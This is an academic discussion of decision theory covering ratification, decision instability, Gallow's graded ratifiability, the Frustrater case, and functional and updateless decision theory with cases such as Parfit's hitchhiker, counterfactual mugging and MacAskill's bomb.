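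In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) thinks that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. The cases are alike in that both two-boxing and shooting are bad news about facts the agent can't change. But after taking both boxes, the agent still thinks she did better than she would have with one, whereas after pulling the trigger, the assassin thinks he should have refrained. So someone can reasonably accept the bad news in Newcomb's problem and still object to the advice to shoot.

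### Deliberation that ends undecided

Ratification has another problem, which Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, credits to Skyrms. An almost perfect predictor has filled a black box and a white box, and you may open one:

| | She predicted black | She predicted white |
|---|---|---|
| You open black | $2 | $1,000 |
| You open white | $1,000,000 | $1 |

Neither option is self-ratifying. Suppose there is a third option, opening neither box, which pays one cent, and that the predictor left both boxes empty if she foresaw this choice. Opening neither is then the only self-ratifying option, since someone who does it has good reason to think the boxes are empty. But it is a silly choice, because opening either box almost certainly pays at least a dollar.

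Skyrms preferred to let the agent keep raising the probability of whichever option currently looks best, as in his response to the tickle defence, but using CDT's scores. If the assassin's probability of shooting is s, his probability for the lesion is 0.2 + 0.7s, and shooting is worth 6 − 14s. At s = 0.1 shooting looks good, so s rises, which lowers the value of shooting. He stops adjusting at s = 3/7, about 43%, where the probability of the lesion is 0.5 and both options are worth 0. The man in Damascus stops at d = 0.5.

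Frank Arntzenius (2008) and Joyce (2012) both reply to Egan in this way. They say rational deliberation can end in a probability distribution over the options instead of a choice, and they accept that the agent may regret whatever he then does. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of the option, while Joyce thinks it doesn't. If deliberation could end in several places, Joyce thinks where it should end depends on where the agent started, but Arntzenius thinks some end points are better than others.

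Reaching such an end point differs from flipping a coin. Death can't predict the coin, so half of the men who flip it survive. But he is right 90% of the time about men who deliberate until d = 0.5 and then end up in one city or the other, so only a tenth of them survive. Likewise, assassins who stop at 43% and then shoot will miss nine times out of ten. Deliberation removes the agent's reason to prefer the other option, but it doesn't make the option he ends up with any safer.

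Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to settle on an option, but Schwarz disagrees. An evidential decision theorist would open the black box, expecting $2 instead of $1. But as she reaches for it, she is almost certain that the white box holds a million and that her choice has no effect on this. Opening the black box therefore seems to Schwarz as irrational as one-boxing. Opening the white box would be irrational too, so he thinks she should remain undecided.

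He then suggests treating indecision as an option. He argues that we directly control what we decide, not what we end up doing. A man who decides to go to Aleppo, for example, must still hire a horse and may never arrive. If deciding is a state of mind that we can choose, being undecided may be another. Ratification then gives sensible answers. In the original two-box case, indecision is the only self-ratifying option. With the one-cent option added, there are two self-ratifying options, and indecision is the better one. Schwarz isn't fully convinced, because the old problem would return if the agent were penalized for being undecided.

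### Degrees of ratifiability

Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, objects that CDT treats predictable information as a surprise. The man knows before he chooses Aleppo that choosing it will be evidence that Death is there, so he should account for this from the start. Gallow still thinks an agent should ignore news about what the world has already provided, such as a full box, but attend to news about how much *difference* her act will make.

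With two options, Gallow does this by comparing how far each one beats the other on the supposition that the agent chooses it. David Barnett arrived at the same rule for two options and called the measure "graded ratifiability". Writing U(B given A) for the causal expected utility of B on the supposition that the agent does A:

Degree of ratifiability of A = U(A given A) − U(B given A)

For the assassin, shooting scores −8 − 0 = −8 and refraining scores 0 − 6 = −6. Neither is self-ratifying, but refraining falls short by less, so he should refrain. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores 1,000 and one-boxing scores −1,000, so the rule agrees with CDT. In the symmetrical Damascus case, both cities score −0.8, so the man may go to either.

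In Gallow's own Damascus case, Death tends to guess Damascus, so he predicts correctly for 90% of the people who go there but only 60% of those who go to Aleppo. If survival is worth 10, Damascus gets 1 − 9 = −8 and Aleppo gets 4 − 6 = −2. The man should go to Aleppo, which also gives him the better chance of survival.

Gallow and Barnett disagree when there are three options. Suppose a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $150 in box P if he expects you to choose Q, $100 in box Q if he expects you to choose R, and $50 in box R if he expects you to choose P. In pairwise comparisons, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. Barnett accepts these circular preferences. Gallow thinks they are irrational, so he follows the strongest reasons first and drops any that would complete a circle. This leaves P above Q and Q above R. He took the method from a voting rule.

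Weirich reports Jack Spencer's (2023) objection that the rule can forbid an option that the agent is going to choose and that has better prospects than the others because of what choosing it reveals. A case of Gallow's shows how. It has the same probabilities as his Damascus case, but a fairy godmother has left cake, worth 10, in the city she predicted the agent would choose. Someone who is certain to go to Aleppo has a 60% chance of finding the cake there and a 40% chance that it is in Damascus. Aleppo gets 6 − 4 = 2, but Damascus gets 9 − 1 = 8, so the rule forbids Aleppo.

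Gallow would reply that she can form the intention to go to Damascus, and then has good reason to expect the cake there. That is a good answer if what she will do is still up to her, but it is less convincing if her certainty is good evidence about where the cake is. She would then be giving up the better chance of cake for the sake of a prediction the godmother probably never made.

### What a stable theory has to give up

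Gallow later proved, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, that any theory like his own has a drawback. He calls a theory *stable* if it ranks all the options using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act, so that its advice can't change as the agent changes her mind about what she will do. EDT is stable and CDT is not.

This means giving up a version of Savage's *sure-thing principle* suited to CDT. Suppose the agent's choice has no influence on whether E is true, and two options are equally rational if E is false. Under this principle, the choice between them should depend only on which is better if E is true.

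Gallow's proof is easier to follow in the Damascus case. Suppose Death predicts perfectly, but there is a 10% chance that he takes the night off and a flood kills everyone in Aleppo. If there is a flood, staying in Damascus is better. If there isn't, the two cities are symmetrical, so a stable theory must rank them equally. The sure-thing principle then implies that staying is better overall.

Supposing the man stays, staying has an expected utility of 0.1 and fleeing 0.9. Supposing he flees, staying has 1 and fleeing 0. The principle implies that adding the same amount to both numbers in either pair, or multiplying both by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking. This is because such changes are equivalent to adding or removing possibilities in which both options have the same utility, and under the principle those possibilities don't matter. Subtract 0.1 from both numbers in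 the first pair and divide by 0.8, and they become 0 and 1. The two pairs are then the same as in the case with a perfect Death and no flood, where neither city is better. So staying both is and isn't better than fleeing, which is a contradiction.

The proof needs two further assumptions, both hard to reject. One is that a risk-neutral agent treats an expected amount like a certain one. The other is that an option is irrational if it always pays less than some fixed amount and every alternative always pays more.

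The result matters because the sure-thing principle is closely related to the dominance reasoning behind two-boxing. Orthodox CDT keeps the principle but is unstable. A stable theory can still recommend two-boxing, as Gallow's does, but it can't justify this by appealing to the sure-thing principle. Gallow also admits that his theory favors a dominated option in unusual cases.

### The frustrating boxes

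Weirich says that, according to Rhys Borchert and Spencer, solutions to decision instability are hard to reconcile with two-boxing. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* makes a narrower argument, about people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and would also take the envelope in a case called the Frustrater. In that case, the agent may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected her to take A, he put the $100 in B, and if he expected her to take B, he put it in A. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

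People who take a box almost always get nothing, so the envelope seems sensible, and EDT recommends it. CDT never does, because the expected utilities of the two boxes always add up to 100, so at least one is worth 50 or more.

Borchert and Spencer then combine the two problems. They double the money in the boxes to $200 and let the agent take the envelope either for free or for $20. A second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if he expects her to pay. Paying is like one-boxing because it costs money and only indicates that more is available. Someone with both intuitions should therefore take the envelope without paying. But if the predictors are perfect, she should pay according to EDT, because she ends up with $60 instead of $40, and take a box according to CDT. No weighted average of the two theories' scores favours the free envelope either. If EDT gets more than half the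 weight, paying scores higher than the free envelope, and otherwise one of the boxes does.

Newer theories fail too. One that Spencer had proposed recommends paying, and Gallow's recommends taking a box. In the original Frustrater, Gallow's theory recommends the envelope, because a box falls short by 40 and the envelope by only 10. When the money in the boxes doubles, the envelope falls short by 60 and the theory recommends a box instead. Borchert and Spencer find this odd, because the predictor frustrates people who take a box just as reliably as before. This is a good objection to Gallow's theory, but it doesn't show that two-boxing is wrong, since a causal decision theorist can give up the intuition about the envelope instead.

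Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, argues that CDT recommends the risky option in such cases only if the agent is neutral about risk. Causal decision theorists can adopt a risk-averse version of CDT that recommends the safe option, or they can say that risk aversion is irrational and dismiss the intuition too. The risk-averse version works well for someone who is undecided between the boxes. Each box is then an even gamble between $100 and nothing, and a cautious person may well prefer the certain $40 in the envelope. But someone who is 95% sure she will take A thinks B almost certainly holds the $100. She sees little risk in switching to B, so she needs to be very cautious to choose the envelope.

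## Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging: cases the entry omits

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision function everywhere it is computed. Weirich's only sentence on FDT in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, whose name he misspells as "Suares", advance it to handle decision instability "even though it permits one-boxing". He does not mention updateless decision theory (UDT), AI alignment, Parfit's hitchhiker or counterfactual mugging.

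"Permits" is too weak. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares write that FDT "recommends one-boxing", and on their formula one-boxing beats two-boxing by $979,000 when the predictor is 99% reliable. FDT's supporters count this recommendation among the theory's successes, but "even though" makes it sound like a drawback of solving instability.

In their version of Death in Damascus, Death predicts perfectly, the man's life is worth $1,000 to him, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. On Joyce's version of CDT, the man deliberates until his probability of staying is 0.5005, and may then do either. If he flees, he still dies and also loses $1. On FDT, he should stay, because Death's prediction depends on the same decision function as his choice. If the function's output were "flee", Death would be in Aleppo, so fleeing is worth −$1 and staying $0, whatever the man expects himself to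 do.

Levinstein and Soares put more weight on a case of Ahmed's in which going to either city is free, but the man can pay $1 for a coin that Death can't predict. On FDT, buying the coin is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499, and going to either city without it is worth 0. On CDT, the coin is also worth 499, but at least one of the cities is always worth 500 or more, so CDT never recommends the coin, just as it never recommends the envelope in the Frustrater. CDT's advice is hard to accept because half of the people who buy the coin survive, while everyone who doesn't buy it dies.

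### How FDT works

The fullest statement of the theory is *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which Yudkowsky and Soares wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organisation. They treat an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as input and outputs an act.

Their central idea is *subjunctive dependence*. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum, even though neither affects the other. In the same way, an accurate prediction of a choice depends on the function that produces the choice. Two calculators that merely happen to be pink don't have colours that depend on each other in this way, because if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

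An agent who follows FDT does this:

1. She draws a diagram like Pearl's, but includes a variable for the output of her decision function.
2. She draws arrows from that variable to her act and to anything else that depends on the same function, such as a prediction.
3. For each possible act, she sets the function's output to that act and recalculates everything that depends on it.
4. She picks the act with the highest expected utility.

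Writing F for her decision function and x for its input, the formulas for the two theories are:

- CDT: Σ P(S | do(act = A)) × U(A & S)
- FDT: Σ P(S | do(F(x) = A)) × U(A & S)

FDT recommends one box in Newcomb's problem because an arrow runs from F(x) to the prediction. In the smoking case, FDT agrees with CDT that the agent should smoke, since F(x) has no arrow to a gene for cancer.

A blackmail case shows more clearly how FDT differs from EDT, though the two can look similar. A homeowner has heard that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter only if she either has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or has termites and won't pay. On EDT she should pay, because paying would then prove that the house is sound. But her decision function has no effect on whether she has termites. If the chance of termites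 is 1%, someone who would pay loses 10,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990 on average, and someone who would refuse loses $10,000. On both FDT and CDT, she should refuse.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to town if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she would really pay. The traveller's life is worth $1,000,000 to her. Counting death as 0, her prospects in the desert are:

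- If she would pay: 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 989,010
- If she would refuse: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Yet once she reaches town, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. Paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, and since she knows it has happened, paying isn't evidence for it either. She compares 999,000 if she pays with 1,000,000 if she doesn't. If she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

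Under FDT, the traveller should pay, because observations play a different role than in CDT and EDT. In those theories, an agent updates on what she sees and ignores possibilities she knows to be false. In FDT, what she sees only determines which output of the function she is choosing, in this case the output for "I am safely in town". The driver's judgement in the desert depended on that output, so the traveller still compares 989,010 with 10,000, although she is no longer in danger.

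Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor put the million in the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees both full. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, for $1,001,000. If she would take both whenever the second box is empty, FDT gives these scores:

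- Take one box on seeing both full: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- Take both on seeing both full: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Many people think the traveller should pay but would take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the details of the stories explain the difference, since the hitchhiker story involves death and a debt to someone who saved your life. Gratitude is a good reason to pay, but it should be counted in the traveller's utilities. Testing the decision theories requires a traveller who cares about neither the driver nor keeping her own promise, and it seems less obviously wrong for that traveller to refuse.

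### Counterfactual mugging

Unlike the traveller, who has at least got her life in return for paying, the person who pays in counterfactual mugging gets nothing. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid him $100 on tails. If it lands tails, he asks you for the $100. He tells you all this after the coin has landed tails. Should you pay?

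Under CDT and EDT, you should refuse to pay, because you would lose $100 and gain nothing. Under UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, you should pay. UDT evaluates *policies*, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation, and you should follow the one that had the highest expected value before any observations came in. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing was worth $0, and learning that the coin landed tails doesn't change either number.

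UDT's recommendation depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If you had always thought the coin had less than about a 1% chance of landing heads, you should refuse according to UDT. So a follower of UDT needs to know which of her past or hypothetical states of belief to judge from, and an ordinary person has no obvious "first" set of probabilities.

FDT also recommends paying if you apply it as in the hitchhiker case, because the prediction on heads depends on the function's output for tails. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies. The two versions can differ when the best response to one observation depends on the response to another. Suppose a predictor pays $100 if you would press a button in both a red room and a blue room, $10 if you would press it in neither, and nothing otherwise. If you assume you won't press it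 in the blue room, you do best not to press it in the red room. Comparing whole policies shows that you should press it in both.

In this form FDT is very close to UDT. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Rob Bensinger says that "FDT" originally meant roughly the family of approaches like UDT. UDT is distinctive in judging policies by prior probabilities, while the FDT papers say more about how a prediction can depend on a function.

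### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), MacAskill argues that ignoring what you can see leads to absurd advice. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Her note says she expected you to take Right. You are the only person alive in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

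FDT recommends Left because, if your function's output were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen Left too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks any decision theory should respect his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, that you should choose the best option when you know exactly what each one will bring. CDT and EDT respect it here and recommend Right.

Abram Demski, who defends UDT in the comments, replies that the story makes this situation almost impossible for someone who would take Left. Suppose you value your life at $10 billion. A policy of taking Left even on seeing a bomb then costs you far less than a cent on average, while a policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Demski thinks we should judge agents by how they do across all the ways the story could have gone. Another commenter adds that if the simulation saw no bomb, UDT recommends the same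 thing as common sense, which is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one.

If the simulation saw a bomb, the disagreement remains. Demski's arithmetic is right, but the person in front of the bomb knows that she is the one in a trillion trillion. Counterfactual mugging raises the same question of whether outcomes you know to be unreal should still count, with only $100 at stake. Someone who would pay the mugger but wouldn't take Left needs a reason to treat the cases differently. The size of the loss isn't enough, because the probabilities more than outweigh it.

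MacAskill also argues that under FDT you would eat an avocado sandwich because you used to expect to prefer avocado, even after learning that you prefer hummus. This objection fails because, as Demski points out, "eat whichever I turn out to like" is also a policy, and it has the highest expected utility in advance.

### Which predictions depend on the function?

MacAskill doubts that FDT recommends taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running anything like your decision function, so FDT should treat her prediction as a correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Levinstein and Soares accept this for a predictor who relies on eye colour. MacAskill thinks FDT loses much of its appeal as a result, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's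 method.

For some people it does depend on that. Neal took a different route to the same verdicts, that you should take two boxes if the predictor uses statistics and one if she simulates you. The harder problem is where to draw the line. Levinstein and Soares say that Death might look up the man's location in an appointment book, and that the book still depends on the man's decision function if the man thinks it is reliable. But eye colour can be a reliable guide too, and they don't explain what makes the book different.

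There may be no fact about which function a physical object computes. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It computes a different function from ours if the sign means "negative" there, but the same function in different notation if the sign means "positive". If which function it computes depends on how we interpret the display, FDT's advice may depend on how we interpret the predictor.

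FDT also requires agents to consider what would have happened if a function had given a different output. This is like considering what would be true if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" part could not be true a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, notes that in mathematics anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT's output were "two boxes", the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars.

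Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, is more optimistic, though he favours CDT. He argues that most people don't need counterpossibles because they don't know which function they use. They can ask what would happen if *whatever function they use* had the output "one box". This is an ordinary possibility, since they could have used a different function. Similarly, the winning lottery number could have been 7 even if it was in fact 12, although the number 12 could not have been 7. The problem is serious for an agent that is certain which function it uses, as an AI with access to its own source code might be. For such agents, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what its words mean, but he admits he has no complete account of which changes are reasonable.

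Artificial agents were the original motivation for FDT, so the gap matters most where its supporters most want to use it. A participant in the 2019 EA Forum discussion *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* quoted an interview in which the philosopher Hilary Greaves said that nobody had written up theories like FDT and UDT as rigorously as CDT and EDT. She couldn't tell whether they were real competitors or only intriguing ideas that might lead to one. Her criticism is fair to FDT, which has a formula but no general method for drawing the diagram, though less fair to UDT in simple cases such as counterfactual mugging, where the probabilities are given and anyone can work out the best policy.

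### Rational acts and profitable dispositions

Schwarz's main objection is that a disposition can benefit you even though the act it leads to is irrational. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay him $1, and you know that you will never face blackmail again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because he would probably have left you alone if you were someone who refuses. Schwarz finds this advice insane because you are already facing blackmail, and avoiding it is no longer an option.

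He accepts that selfish people might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT. But he thinks that bears on a different question, which is what rule an engineer should build into an agent. Even then, he would build in CDT and change what the agent wants. For example, a CDT agent who cares about her twin stays silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one who hates giving in doesn't pay blackmailers.

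Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we should call a way of deciding rational if it gets the agent more of what she wants. They limit this to "fair" problems, where the payoffs depend on acts and predictions of acts, not on the theory behind them. Schwarz answers that a causal decision theorist won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. He prefers to compare how well agents do once they are in a given problem, however they got there. He admits he can't prove that his test is better.

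Weirich's entry explains how a disposition to one-box can be rational when the act is not by distinguishing two ways of evaluating an act. Two-boxing is rational if we take the agent's circumstances as given and ignore any earlier mistakes, but the two-boxer may fall short if we also count earlier mistakes, such as failing to prepare. His view would imply that the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker should make herself someone who pays, if she can, and that paying is still irrational once she is in town.

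The entry also provides the basis for an objection to UDT. Weirich says the rule of maximising utility applies only to options an agent can adopt immediately and at will. He uses this restriction to answer arguments about sequences of choices, but it seems to apply to policies too. When the mugger asks for $100, you can hand it over or keep it, but you can't choose what you would have done if the coin had landed heads. A defender of UDT would say this misdescribes the choice, since the predictor's decision on heads depends on what you do now.

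Participants in the EA Forum discussion similarly distinguished a *criterion of rightness*, a standard for judging acts, from a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing them. One participant sympathetic to CDT said that academic philosophers mostly want the criterion, while AI safety researchers want to know what to build. This participant would not build an AI that always did what CDT recommends, and argued that CDT itself advises against building one, since a one-boxing AI would have better effects. Weirich also separates maximising as a procedure from maximising as a standard in his section on generalising expected utility, but he doesn't connect the distinction with FDT.

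A defender of FDT replied that the decision procedure CDT recommends adopting is strange. Suppose an agent who follows CDT can rewrite her decision procedure on Tuesday. She will make herself take one box whenever the predictor studies her after the change, because the change can cause those predictions. But if he studied her on Monday, she will still take both. The boxes and the predictor's accuracy are the same either way, so the date seems a poor reason to choose differently. A causal decision theorist can answer that the date matters because it determines what she can still affect, and CDT evaluates acts by their effects.

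Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, works out when a one-boxing procedure pays. He imagines a policy-maker who can give a whole population the same decision theory and wants people to end up as well off as possible. Let Δ be the difference that switching everyone from EDT to CDT makes to the probability that the predictor expects two boxes. The switch gains each person the small prize and lowers the chance of the large one by Δ. CDT therefore does better if and only if:

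Δ < small prize / large prize

With the usual amounts, the threshold is 0.001. If the predictor can detect people's decision theory even slightly, the policy-maker should promote a theory that recommends one box. If the predictor uses only nationality, Δ is zero and two-boxers get $1,000 more. Sjölander doesn't calculate a score for FDT, but it should do well in both cases, since it recommends one box to people whose decision function the predictor has modelled and two boxes to people he has judged by nationality. Sjölander's measure ranks theories by the results of giving them to people, so it helps determine which decision procedure to promote but doesn't settle the criterion of rightness.
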